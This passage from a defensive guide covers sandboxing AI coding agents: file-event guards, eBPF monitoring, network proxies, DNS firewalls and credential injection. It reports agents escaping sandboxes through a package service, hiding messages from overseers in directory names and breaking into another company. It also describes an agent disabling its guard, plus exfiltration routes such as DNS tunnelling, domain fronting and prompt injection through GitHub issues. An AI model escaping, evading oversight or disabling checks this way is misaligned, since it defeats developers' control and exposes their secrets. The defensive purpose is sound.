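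The same restriction means that if the agent asks a system service to open an application, the guard probably can't control what that application does, because it isn't the guard's descendant. In *Is there some tutorial for the new `es_new_descendants_client` function?*, Elliott, another Apple engineer, argues that the feature is still worth using because it is hard to write a fixed sandbox in advance without leaving holes, particularly when each agent needs different limits.

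### Events that never arrive

A guard receives events through a queue of limited length. If files change faster than the guard can check them, the queue fills up and the kernel discards further events. Suppose installing packages produces 10,000 events per second and the guard can process 2,000. A queue of 16,384 events, the fixed limit for fanotify before Linux 5.13, would fill in about two seconds. Coding agents often install packages and run builds, so the queue can overflow even without an attacker.

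All four interfaces indicate in some way that events were lost. Inotify and fanotify add an overflow event. FSEvents sets a flag, after which the guard has to rescan every directory it monitors. Endpoint Security numbers the messages of each type, so a jump from 50 to 61 means that ten are missing. A rescan shows the current state of the files but not what happened during the gap, so it will miss a file that a script created, uploaded and deleted in that time.

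In *FSEvents vs Endpoint Security Framework for a macOS file-operation audit product*, Elliott guesses that a Mac normally opens between 100 and 1,000 files per second, and that an attacking process could easily open 10,000 or more. He advises developers to treat any lost event as a fault in the guard's design and to test under extreme loads, because normal use won't reveal such faults.

Some directories may also go unwatched. Inotify doesn't include subdirectories automatically, so the guard has to add a watch for each one. `npm install` may create a directory and fill it with files before the guard adds the watch. The guard can find these files by scanning the directory immediately after adding the watch. The number of watches is also limited, and Watchexec's *Linux inotify limits* points out that all of a user's applications share the limit. If the developer's editor and test runner have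 used most of it, the guard may be unable to watch the rest of the project, and should then report an error instead of carrying on.

Fanotify avoids this problem because it can cover a whole mount or filesystem. A guard that covers one mount receives only the events that pass through that mount. Bubblewrap gives sandboxed commands their own mounts, so the guard could miss everything a sandboxed agent does. A guard that covers the filesystem receives events for changes made through any of its mounts. With either option, an edit to `~/.zshrc` would still go unexamined if the guard's rules apply only to the repository.

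Programs can also map a file into memory and change it there without the usual read and write calls. Inotify and fanotify don't report these changes. Endpoint Security reports when a program opens and maps the file but, as Elliott explains, gives the client no control after that. FSEvents does report the changes, because it records changes on the disk regardless of how a program makes them. A guard on macOS could use both Endpoint Security and FSEvents.

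Even when the event arrives, the file may have changed again before the guard reads it. In *Can FSEvents include Snapshots of the Changed Files?*, Barsky asked Apple whether a notification could include a copy of the file as it was at that moment, and suspected that it could not. He works on rust-analyzer, a programming tool that has to read files as they change. If rust-analyzer misses a version, it can read the file again after the next event, but a guard that does the same may have missed the version that contained the key.

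### False alarms and shared folders

Pattern checks also catch legitimate work. deadpush treats a committed `CLAUDE.md` as debris, but many teams commit this file deliberately. Its list of risky code includes starting other programs, which build scripts often do. If a developer asks the agent to remove dead code and a module shrinks from 400 lines to 180, the guard will flag the change, even though it may be what the developer wanted. It would pass a version with 220 lines, even if the deleted lines included the calculation of the total.

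A mistaken quarantine does more harm than a mistaken warning, because it removes a file that something may need. The agent may find its new file missing, write it again and lose it again. deadpush lets the developer mark a finding as a false alarm and suppresses similar ones. A team trying out any guard should probably start with warnings only, as Grasso recommends for Prempti, then turn on quarantine for the checks that prove reliable.

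The risk grows when a person and an agent work in the same folder. If the developer replaces the shop's payment key by editing `.env` by hand, a guard that uses inotify receives the same event as if the agent had written the key. If the guard then quarantines the file, the shop's local server will stop working. When the developer switches branches, hundreds of files can change within a second, much as they would if an agent had rewritten the project. The guard's own repairs also produce events, which it has to ignore to avoid a loop.

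A process ID identifies the program that accessed a file, such as `node` or `git`, but both the developer and the agent use those programs. To tell who was responsible, the guard has to trace the program's parent processes back to the harness or the developer's terminal, and a short-lived process may end before it can do so. Giving the agent its own worktree is simpler, since nearly all changes there should then be the agent's. A separate user account is better still, because it identifies the agent's processes however they started.

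### Stopping the agent from disabling the guard

A guard that runs under the developer's account has the same weakness as Prempti. Any unsandboxed command from the agent can stop it, change its settings or empty the quarantine folder. This could happen without an attacker, since an agent whose files keep disappearing could trace the cause to the guard and stop it to continue its task.

The guard's data needs the same protection as its process. deadpush stores its list of suppressed findings in `.deadpush/learned_patterns.json`. If the agent can write to that file, it can switch off a check without interfering with the guard's process. The quarantine folder may contain real keys, so the agent shouldn't be able to read it.

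deadpush addresses this with an optional hardened mode, which needs administrator rights to install. According to the documentation:

- the guard runs under a separate account called `_deadpush`, so that the agent can't stop it
- the Git hooks carry a flag that only an administrator can remove, and the guard repairs them if they change
- access rules restrict what the agent's account can do in the repository.

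The project's automated tests can't confirm any of this because they run without administrator rights or a real service manager, the part of the system that keeps background programs running. Instead, the developer provides a script that checks each guarantee on a clean machine. Anyone relying on a guard like this should run such a script on their own system, and again after updates.

A guard should run under a separate account, whoever makes it. This also gives the guard its own allowance of inotify watches. But the separation fails if the agent can get administrator rights, for example because the developer's account can use `sudo` without a password. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox that stops them from gaining privileges prevents this.

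Systems also differ in what happens when a guard stops. If a fanotify guard exits while programs are waiting for its answer, Linux allows all the pending requests. On macOS, a client can choose whether the system allows or denies a request that passes its deadline. A harness that depends on a guard should therefore check that the guard is still running, and pause the agent if it isn't.

### Monitoring system calls with eBPF

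File events show what happened to a file but not how one action led to another, such as how a script the agent wrote yesterday came to read the cloud credentials today. Linux can provide more of this history through eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Each program is attached to a point in the kernel's code, such as the start of a new process or the end of a file write, and runs whenever execution reaches that point.

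A faulty program in the kernel could crash the machine, so Linux checks each one with a verifier before loading it. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier rejects a program unless it can establish, among other things, that the program will finish and will access only valid memory. Loading a program also requires special privileges, which keeps an ordinary agent process from removing or replacing the monitor.

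Agent-Warden uses eBPF to mark everything that an agent may have influenced. Suppose the agent runs a command that writes `sync.sh` and then exits. An hour later, a scheduled job that the agent didn't start reads the script and runs it. Agent-Warden would apply its rules like this:

1. The agent's process already has a mark, and the command it starts inherits it.
2. When the command writes `sync.sh`, the file receives the mark.
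3. When the command ends, Agent-Warden records a link back to the agent, so that the connection survives the short-lived process.
4. When the scheduled job reads `sync.sh`, the job receives the mark too, and so does any file it then writes.

An inotify log would contain a write and a later read, but not the connection between them. In a controlled test of such a chain, Cui and colleagues reconstructed the link between the processes, which was missing from the application's own trace. Monitoring added 0.2% to 3.5% to the total running time across their test workloads on two types of processor, which is low enough for everyday use if other workloads behave similarly.

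The marks show only that the agent may have influenced a file or process, not that it was responsible for a change. If the developer opens the agent's version of the cart module in an editor, the editor reads a marked file and becomes marked. Every file the developer then saves from that editor is marked too. On a laptop where a person and an agent share a project, the marks could soon cover most of the developer's own work. Agent-Warden follows only processes and ordinary files, so it would not record an upload. It also doesn't block anything.

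System calls don't reveal intent either. The cart tests and a malicious package may both open `.env` and then connect to a server, and the two sequences can be identical even though the task called for only one of them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to supply this context by also capturing the agent's encrypted exchanges with its language model. The system matches the model's prompts and responses with the system calls that followed, and uses a second model to interpret the result. This could expose a command that did far more than the agent had described. But the second model can misjudge the evidence, as can the classifiers that review tool calls, and a malicious package may leave nothing in the conversation to compare.

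### Keeping a useful record

A log of file activity can help a developer work out which keys to replace and which files to restore, even when the guard failed to prevent the damage. Each entry needs the time, the path, the operation, the process and its parents, and the guard's decision. A hash of the file's contents lets the developer confirm which version the guard examined. The log shouldn't include the contents, or it will become another place where keys can leak.

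The log should also separate observations from inferences. Elliott points out that the filesystem has no general operation for copying a file, and he calls copying "a commonly agreed-upon user hallucination". A program opens one file and writes similar contents to another, and the guard has to infer the copy. If the agent duplicates `.env`, the log should record the opening and the write as facts, and the copying as an inference that could be wrong.

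The guard should also log gaps in its coverage, such as a two-second queue overflow during `npm install`. Otherwise, someone investigating a leak may take the absence of a logged read of `.env` as evidence that no program read it. The log is trustworthy only if the agent can't alter it, so it needs to be stored under the guard's own account or on another machine. Fanotify can also have the kernel's audit system record each decision to allow or deny an access.

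## Controlling network traffic to stop data leaving

A guard process usually can't take back a key after a script has uploaded it, so the upload itself has to fail. A network filter blocks it by refusing connections to servers the task doesn't need. This works well against unknown servers if the filter covers every route out of the sandbox, but it gives much less protection against leaks through servers the task needs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service that their sandbox allowed.

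### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. In his view, users can stay safe only by avoiding the combination of all three.

His argument is about prompt injection, where untrusted content is what makes the agent send the data. Coding agents can leak data for other reasons too. A malicious package doesn't need to influence the model, and the agent that tried to post a script to GitHub Gist was only trying to debug it. More generally, then, a leak needs sensitive data within reach, a cause for sending it and an outbound channel. Different controls act on each condition:

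| Condition | Example in the web shop | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data within reach | the payment key in `.env` | limits on reading files; keeping credentials away from the agent |
| A cause for sending it | injected text, a malicious package or the agent's own mistake | avoiding untrusted material; approvals and classifiers |
| An outbound channel | a connection to an outside server | network filters |

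Of the conditions that allow a leak, exposure to untrusted code is the hardest to remove, because a coding agent has to read and run code that strangers wrote. Approvals and classifiers only make a leak less likely. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. He had collected dozens of such leaks in commercial products, and vendors usually fixed them by closing the outbound channel.

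File and network limits also depend on each other, as Anthropic argued when it introduced Claude Code's sandbox in 2025. If the network is open, an agent that can read SSH keys can send them out. If the agent can write anywhere, it can add a command to `~/.zshrc` that will later run outside the sandbox with full network access.

NVIDIA lists network filtering among its mandatory controls, partly because it also blocks connections that would let an attacker operate the developer's machine remotely.

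### One request through a filtering proxy

A proxy is a program that makes network connections on behalf of other programs. Claude Code runs one outside the sandbox and blocks every other route to the internet. It allows no domains at first, so the web shop's developer might add these settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org", "*.webshop.example"],
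      "deniedDomains": ["admin.webshop.example"]
    }
  }
}
```

Suppose the agent then runs `npm install lodash`:

1. **Direct route.** `npm` has no direct connection to the internet. On Linux, its traffic can leave the sandbox only through a local socket that leads to the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy and tries to connect by itself will fail.
2. **Requested hostname.** `npm` asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`.
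3. **Allowlist check.** The proxy compares that name with both lists. A denied domain stays blocked even if a wildcard would allow it, so the agent can reach the shop's test server but not its admin page.
4. **Connection.** The name is on the allowlist, so the proxy connects to the registry and passes the encrypted data in both directions.
5. **Refusal.** Code in the new package then asks for a connection to a server that isn't on the list. The proxy holds the request, and Claude Code prompts the developer. If the organisation has set `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, Claude Code blocks the connection without a prompt.

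According to Anthropic, approving a prompt adds the host to the allowed list, so later commands can use it too. A developer who approves `github.com` for one download therefore lets every package that runs afterwards connect to it. NVIDIA considers this inadequate and wants a separate decision each time a connection would break the isolation rules. To reduce prompts, it recommends a narrow allowlist for routine traffic, along with a company denylist that users can't override.

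Like the rest of the sandbox, the proxy doesn't cover Claude Code's web tool or local tool servers, so the agent may still reach a blocked host through them. The web tool has its own domain rules, and a team needs to restrict tool servers separately.

Vercel Sandbox, a cloud service that runs code in microVMs, puts its firewall on the host machine. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that Linux redirects all outgoing TCP connections and DNS queries through this firewall, so programs don't need proxy settings. Even code with full administrator rights inside the microVM can't switch it off. But the default allows all traffic, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, so the firewall only helps once the developer has chosen a stricter policy.

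Developers should also check what an empty allowlist does. Tuttle mentions filters that allow all traffic when the list is empty, whereas Vercel's filter blocks it all.

### Filtering by hostname or decrypting the traffic

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname that the program requests, without decrypting the traffic. Vercel's firewall reads the hostname from Server Name Indication (SNI), a field that the program sends unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection. Both filters can distinguish `github.com` from `pypi.org`, but without decrypting the connection they can't distinguish one GitHub repository from another, or a download from an upload.

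The hostname also comes from the program in the sandbox, and that program may be malicious. Both companies warn about domain fronting, in which a request names an approved host in its unencrypted part and a different host in its encrypted part. If the two hosts share servers, the request may reach the unapproved one. Many providers reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't block them by default. Vercel recommends allowing specific hostnames whose servers don't host anything else.

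A proxy that decrypts traffic can compare the two names and check the rest of the request. Normally, a website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority (CA) that the program trusts. The proxy instead creates a certificate for the site and signs it with its own CA. The program accepts this certificate only if someone has added the proxy's CA to its list of trusted CAs. The proxy can then read the request, apply its rules and open a second encrypted connection to the real site.

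| | Filtering by hostname | Decrypting |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter can check | the requested host | the host, path, method, headers and contents |
| Can it limit access to one repository? | no | yes |
| Who can read the traffic | the program and the website | the program, the website and the proxy |
| Setup in the sandbox | little or none | every program has to trust the proxy's CA |

Decryption requires a lot of trust in the proxy, which can read every password and file that passes through it. Anyone who steals the CA's private key could impersonate any website to the programs that trust it. Vercel and Cloudflare (2026) reduce this risk by creating a separate CA for each sandbox. Vercel discards the CA when the sandbox stops and decrypts only connections whose rules require it. A team that runs its own decrypting proxy should install the CA only inside the sandbox, so that the developer's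 browser doesn't trust it.

Some programs also stop working. An application with its own list of trusted CAs needs separate configuration. On macOS, tools written in Go, such as `gh` and `terraform`, may fail certificate checks in Claude Code's sandbox. For teams with a decrypting proxy, Anthropic provides a setting called `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`, which gives up some isolation to make inspection work.

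A filter that searches decrypted traffic for a payment key will miss it if a script encrypted the key before sending it. Rules that limit which requests a program may make are more reliable, because they don't depend on recognising the secret.

### DNS queries can carry data

Before a program can connect to `registry.npmjs.org`, it needs the server's numeric address, which it gets from the domain name system (DNS). The program sends the name to a resolver, which consults other servers until it reaches one responsible for that domain. If the domain belongs to an attacker, the attacker's server receives the name the program looked up. That name can include stolen data, so a lookup can leak a secret even if the firewall blocks any connection that follows.

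Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code written by AI agents. Its sandbox mode blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed DNS queries to outside domains. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) disclosed the problem in March 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the environment still reported that network access was disabled while the researchers extracted files through DNS.

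The damage depended on what the interpreter's account was allowed to read. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket in the customer's AWS account and had full access to the secrets stored there. A narrower role would have exposed much less data.

Amazon changed its position several times. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) dates the private report to September 2025. By November, Amazon had made a fix and withdrawn it. In December, it decided to change the documentation instead, and in March it described the behaviour as intended. According to BeyondTrust's timeline, Amazon closed the DNS channel on April 15, 2026, so the news coverage from March is out of date on this point.

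AWS's *Resource management* now describes sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services". For sensitive work, Amazon recommended VPC mode, which connects the code interpreter to a private network where the customer controls the firewall. AWS's automated check *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* marks custom interpreters in public or sandbox mode as non-compliant.

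The general remedy is to apply the allowlist to DNS as well. Vercel filters DNS queries using the same domain policy as connections. NVIDIA recommends limiting the sandbox to trusted resolvers, but this only partly solves the problem because an ordinary resolver may be trustworthy and still forward the query to the attacker's server. The resolver also needs to refuse names that aren't on the allowlist.

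AWS's *Network architecture* describes a DNS firewall for a sample system that runs coding agents. It works through three rules in order:

1. Allow the domains that most tasks need, including GitHub, the npm and Python package registries, and AWS's own services.
2. Allow any further domains that the configuration for a repository lists.
3. Log or block everything else.

The system starts in observation mode, in which the last rule only logs traffic, so the firewall doesn't stop any leaks. AWS recommends one to two weeks of real use in this mode to find missing domains before turning on blocking.

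Two design choices weaken this firewall even when blocking is on. All agents share one allowlist, so a domain added for one repository can be reached by agents working on any other. The firewall also lets queries through if it fails, because AWS didn't want a temporary fault to end sessions that can last eight hours. A team with more valuable data might prefer the firewall to block queries when it fails, and accept the lost work.

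DNS filtering also can't stop a program that already has a server's numeric address, because the program doesn't need to look it up. AWS considers this acceptable for a confused agent, which will normally use domain names, but not for a sophisticated attacker. Blocking these connections would require a firewall that checks the connections themselves. AWS estimates that its firewall costs about $274 a month per endpoint, compared with less than $1 a month for the DNS queries. For the web shop, where a malicious package is a realistic threat, a DNS filter alone would not be enough.

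### Local sockets and private addresses

The Unix domain sockets described earlier have no hostname for a network filter to check. Docker's socket can expose the host's files, and it also offers a way around the proxy, because a container that Docker starts can have its own network access. Claude Code's `allowUnixSockets` setting allows access to particular sockets for tools that need them. Before allowing a socket, the developer should find out what the program at the other end can do.

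Private addresses are IP addresses reserved for internal networks, such as those beginning with 10. A developer's laptop may be able to reach test databases and admin pages that have weak passwords, or none, because nobody outside the company can connect to them. An agent running on the laptop is inside the same network, so it may be able to reach them too.

The internal metadata service on cloud machines is especially sensitive because it gives programs temporary credentials for the cloud account. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* describes how researchers at Zenity Labs obtained such credentials from AWS's AgentCore with a single prompt. The default role had excessive permissions, so the credentials also gave access to other agents' source code and stored conversations. AWS had moved AgentCore to a newer version of the metadata service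 by February 2026, but didn't fix the permissions until September.

A domain allowlist isn't enough to block private addresses, because a permitted name might point to one. The filter also has to check the address before allowing the connection. Vercel's firewall does this, and its denied address ranges take precedence over allowed domains.

Allowing an address range can also undo the domain rules. In Vercel's firewall, code can connect to any address in an allowed range without giving a hostname, so a range that covers the whole internet makes the domain list ineffective. If a policy allows address ranges but no domains, DNS is also unrestricted, even when all the ranges are private. A developer who opens one internal database this way could unintentionally recreate the weakness in Amazon's sandbox mode. Adding a domain rule restricts DNS again.

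### Allowed servers that accept uploads

Many of the servers that a coding agent needs also accept data. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can create a path for exfiltration. Suppose the agent commits the web shop's payment key by accident, or injected text tells it to. Whether the push leaks the key depends on who can read the target:

| Target of the push | Host | Who receives the key |
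|---|---|---|
| the company's private repository | `github.com` | colleagues with access |
| a public copy of the shop's code | `github.com` | anyone |
| a private repository owned by an attacker | `github.com` | the attacker |

A hostname filter treats all three pushes the same. Removing the developer's GitHub login might not prevent the last one, because the attacker could supply a login with the injected instructions. Even the push to the company's repository would put the key in its history, where more people could read it.

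The filter therefore needs to check the repository as well as the host. The cloud version of Claude Code sends all Git traffic through a proxy, which checks that the agent is pushing to the configured branch and an approved repository, then adds the real GitHub login to the request. Auto mode's classifier also checks the destination of a push, but the proxy uses a fixed rule rather than a model's judgement.

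Other tools can send data to the same host. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, through which an agent could read public issues and private repositories and create pull requests. An attacker could file an issue telling the agent to copy private code into a pull request that the attacker can read. All of this would go through GitHub, so a rule that allows or blocks the whole domain could not stop the leak without also stopping normal work.

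Package registries accept uploads too, since developers publish packages there. The cart task only requires downloads. With a decrypting filter, the developer can permit those and refuse the rest. In Vercel's format, the policy might look like this:

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "registry.npmjs.org": [
      {
        "match": { "method": ["GET"] },
        "transform": [{ "headers": { "Host": "registry.npmjs.org" } }]
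      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule applies to GET requests, the type that `npm` uses for downloads. It sets the hostname inside the request to the approved one, which prevents domain fronting. The second rule refuses every other request. Without it, the firewall would pass uploads to the registry, because a rule in Vercel's system doesn't affect requests it doesn't match. The policy would also block `npm`'s security audit, which sends a list of packages to the registry, so a team that relies on the audit would have to add a rule for it.

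A download request can still carry data in its address. The data would go to the registry's servers, where an attacker normally couldn't read it, so the policy removes the most obvious danger, but a leak is still possible.

### Why volume limits don't protect short secrets

A limit on how much data may leave seems like a simple safeguard, but credentials are too short for it to help. Suppose an access token has 40 random characters, each of which can be one of 62 letters and digits. The information it contains is

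40 × log₂ 62 ≈ 40 × 5.95 ≈ 238 bits,

or about 30 bytes. The ordinary headers of a web request are usually much longer than that. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a day, the agent could still send more than 33,000 such tokens every day. A limit low enough to stop a single token would also stop every normal request.

Slow channels can also leak the token. A DNS name can contain up to 253 characters, so the whole token fits in one lookup. A channel that carried only one bit per request would need 238 requests, and installing a large project's packages can generate more than that.

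Volume limits are more useful for large amounts of data. If the web shop's repository contains 50 megabytes of code and images, copying it uncompressed under the same limit would take 50 days. OpenAI now uses volume-based detection on its research network, along with other checks. An alert for large transfers could reveal someone copying a codebase or a customer database, but the developer shouldn't rely on it to protect the payment key.

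### When an allowed service connects somewhere else

A service that an agent is allowed to reach may have wider network access than the agent does. If the agent can control the service, it gains that access too. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) makes this argument in response to OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

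OpenAI's technical report explains that the agents had no direct internet access. To install software, they used an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service. This service could reach the internet, so it became the agents' route to it. From May, the agents also used the service to leave notes for one another, with shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. Leaving notes required only an allowed service that accepted writes, not a flaw in the software.

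In May, during a training run, an agent made an early attempt to reach outside its sandbox while doing ordinary office work. It had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch material from outside. That attempt failed, but by the end of the month other agents had reached the internet in a similar way. The cause was a task the agents couldn't complete inside the sandbox, not injected instructions.

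On July 5 and 6, after agents had taken control of Artifactory and overloaded it, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. By July 8, agents were passing messages in directory names instead. On July 9, the network controls blocked one agent from connecting directly to the internet, but the agent then reached it through another flaw in Artifactory.

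Most coding agents are much less likely to do this. The incident mainly involved an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards to measure the models' hacking ability. But many companies give their build machines and agents access to a package proxy, and a malicious package could attack it too. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that a new version of Artifactory listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, so anyone running an older version should update it.

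Updates alone wouldn't have prevented the incident, because the flaws were unknown at the time. GitLab recommends measures that don't depend on knowing the flaw:

- Block every part of the package service that a client doesn't need for downloads, including its administration and token-renewal functions.
- Let the service connect only to the registries it serves.
- Watch for unusual activity, such as connections that stay open, large outgoing transfers or many requests for packages that don't exist.
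- Secure the service as if it were open to the public internet, since untrusted code can reach it.

The limit on the service's own connections would probably have helped most in this case. Agents that took over Artifactory still could not have reached Hugging Face unless its address was on the service's list.

OpenAI has since tightened outbound access in a similar way. High-risk workloads now run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one across the wider cluster. OpenAI also added controls to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. This is the company's own account, and the report doesn't include an independent test of the changes.

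*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October the security company AIR found a way for an agent to get data past Vercel Sandbox's allowlist without taking over an approved server. While processing a specially made certificate from the sandbox, an approved server could contact a second server controlled by an attacker and pass on data. The firewall didn't block this because the sandbox itself connected only to the approved server.

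AIR told Smalley that Vercel needed time to develop a fix, and Vercel had not commented when the article appeared. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the method, but couldn't rule it out. AIR also thought the flaw had existed for a long time. If so, it was probably present in August, when Vercel launched a two-week contest with $1 million for people who could break its sandbox. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that the contest explicitly covered the firewall.

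Until there is a fix, teams can allow fewer servers and keep valuable secrets out of the sandbox. A decrypting proxy might also help, because it makes its own connection to the server and doesn't have to pass on a certificate from the sandbox. A team that runs the approved server can also restrict that server's outgoing connections, as GitLab recommends for package services.

### Closing the network before the tests run

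Like Sandlock, Vercel Sandbox can cut off network access partway through a task. The agent can install packages while it has access to the registry, then run the cart tests under `deny-all`, which also blocks DNS. During the tests, no server is allowed, so none can receive the payment key or pass it on.

Closing the network after installation protects secrets only if they are added after it closes. Some packages run code during installation, so if `.env` is already in the sandbox, that code can read the key while the registry is still reachable. The key could also leak if the developer reopens the network to upload the finished work, because a script may have saved a copy. It would be safer to stop the remaining processes before reopening the network, then move only the reviewed changes to a clean environment and push from there.

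The harness also has to confirm that the policy has changed before it starts the tests. Vercel's update can fail, which may leave the old policy in place. If the harness ignores the error, the tests could run with the registry still open.

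## Keeping credentials away from the agent

A network filter gives little protection against leaks to servers the task needs, so it is safer to keep valuable keys out of the sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox can add the key to approved requests, so code inside can't copy it. That code can still use the key through the proxy, so the key's permissions need limits too. The proxy also has to check where it sends each key, which Docker's product failed to do until a fix in November 2026.

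### Where a developer's credentials sit

Development credentials are spread over several places, and closing one leaves the others open:

| Place | Example for the web shop | How a command gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (named values that each process carries) | `GH_TOKEN`, a token for the code host | receives a copy when it starts |
| Dotfiles (settings files whose names begin with a dot) | `.env`, `~/.npmrc`, the files in `~/.ssh` | opens the file |
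| Credential helpers | `gh auth token`, which prints the developer's GitHub token | runs the helper |
| Agent sockets | the SSH agent, a background program that holds unlocked SSH keys | asks the program to sign a login |
| CI secrets | the key that deploys the shop | reads a variable or file that the build server supplies |

Continuous integration (CI) means automatically building and testing code on a server. The SSH agent long predates AI agents and is unrelated to them.

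Malicious packages already search most of these places. OSV's *MAL-2026-12055* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source security problems, describes an npm package that searched for secrets as soon as a developer installed it. It looked in `~/.ssh`, `~/.npmrc`, `~/.gitconfig` and browser profiles, and collected variables that usually contain npm, GitHub and AWS credentials. OSV's *MAL-2026-13280* (2026) describes a package whose name resembled that of a popular Docker library. It sent every environment variable to its author when a program loaded it.

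Malware can also use a coding agent to search for credentials. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an attack called s1ngularity, in which a poisoned npm package looked for an AI agent on the machine and told it to find credentials. Docker sells a sandbox for agents and has an interest in such stories, but an agent that can read the developer's whole account can do so for anyone who manages to start it.

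### What environment scrubbing removes

A new process normally receives a copy of its parent's environment variables. If the web shop's developer sets `GH_TOKEN` in a terminal and starts the agent there, the harness gets the token. The harness passes it to the shell, which passes it to `npm test` and so to every package the tests load. None of them has to open a file to get the token, so the read restrictions on credential folders described earlier don't apply.

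Environment scrubbing means removing variables before a command starts. The harness can remove those with suspicious names, or keep only those on a list:

| Variable | Remove names containing `TOKEN`, `KEY` or `SECRET` | Keep only `PATH`, `HOME` and `LANG` |
|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | kept | kept |
| `GH_TOKEN` | removed | removed |
| `DATABASE_URL`, which includes a password | kept | removed |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, the address of the SSH agent | kept | removed |
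| `NODE_ENV`, a harmless setting | kept | removed |

The list of permitted variables is safer because it doesn't depend on guessing how people name their secrets. It takes more work to set up, since the cart tests may fail until the developer adds `NODE_ENV`.

Scrubbing the environment removes only the command's own copy of the credentials. The tests can still load `.env`, and `gh auth token` may still print the token. Removing `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` takes away the path to the SSH agent's socket, but any program that finds the socket can still use it. On Linux, a process can often read the starting environment of other processes under the same account, including the harness, so the sandbox has to hide those processes too.

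### How secret injection works

With secret injection, a program outside the sandbox adds the credential to a request after the request leaves the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends this for secrets that would otherwise be stored in environment variables, but doesn't list it as a mandatory control.

Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, works this way. Suppose the agent has fixed the cart and wants to open a pull request. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes roughly this sequence:

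1. **Storage.** Before the session, the developer runs `sbx secret set github` on the laptop. Docker saves the token in the operating system's keychain, or in a permission-protected file on Linux machines without one.
2. **Placeholder.** Inside the sandbox, the agent has only a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`.
3. **Request.** The agent's GitHub tool sends a request to `api.github.com`, with the dummy value where the token belongs.
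4. **Destination check.** A proxy on the laptop intercepts the request and checks whether it is going to a service for which the sandbox may use a credential.
5. **Injection.** The proxy looks up the real token and writes it into the request's authentication header.
6. **Forwarding.** The proxy sends the request to GitHub.

A package that copies the sandbox's environment gets only the placeholder `proxy-managed`, which is useless outside the sandbox. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to change the header, so it needs the same trust as the decrypting filters in the previous section.

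If a proxy replaces placeholders with real keys in the body of a request, code in the sandbox could post a placeholder in a comment on an approved website and then read the real key from the published comment. For custom secrets, Docker now replaces the placeholder only in headers, whereas an earlier version replaced it anywhere in the request.

The proxy also has to mask secrets in replies, such as the new token a service returns when a developer signs in through the sandbox. *Docker Sandboxes*, stack.watch's list of the product's known flaws, includes one from October 2026 in which unusual capitalization in a hostname let such a token through unmasked.

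Instead of storing a token, the developer can have Docker run a credential helper on the laptop when the proxy needs a token. Docker advises keeping the helper and any files it loads outside directories that the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could edit a program that the laptop later runs with the developer's full access.

Header injection doesn't work for every secret. The cart tests log in to a database, and database logins usually don't use web requests, so a proxy of this kind can't supply the password. The developer can instead give the tests a separate database with invented customers and a password that opens nothing else.

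### Using a key without seeing it

Injection keeps a key secret but doesn't by itself limit what the key can be used for. The same has always been true of SSH agents. Docker can forward the developer's SSH agent into the sandbox, where programs can request signatures from it but can't read or copy the private key. A program needs only a signature to log in to a server as the developer, if the network rules allow the connection.

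The same is true of the GitHub token. Docker's built-in GitHub service adds it to requests to several addresses, including `gist.github.com`. A malicious package in the sandbox could therefore publish the shop's source code under the developer's name, or delete a branch, without seeing the token.

Hiding the token's value is still worthwhile because a thief with a copy can use it from anywhere until it expires or someone cancels it. Without a copy, the thief has to send every request through the proxy and loses access when the developer stops the sandbox. One exception is a token that can create further credentials, because the thief could use it to set up a login that keeps working after the sandbox stops.

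Other controls have to limit how an agent uses a credential. The filter can restrict requests, as in the registry policy shown earlier, and the developer can reserve a secret for one sandbox. Docker makes service secrets available to every sandbox by default, so an agent working on an unfamiliar repository can also use a key stored for the shop.

The proxy must also remove credentials that it didn't add. Another October flaw listed by stack.watch let code in the sandbox attach an attacker's credential alongside the developer's. Some services could then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account, and any data in it would end up there, even though the developer's key stayed secret.

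### A token for one branch and one hour

The most dependable way to limit how a token can be used is to issue one that can do very little. Suppose the web shop's developer can write to 30 repositories and has a personal token that lasts 90 days. For the cart task, a service outside the sandbox could instead issue a token that works only for the shop's repository and expires after an hour. A rule on the code host could restrict that token to pushing to the branch `fix-cart`.

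| | Full personal token | Token for the cart task |
|---|---|---|
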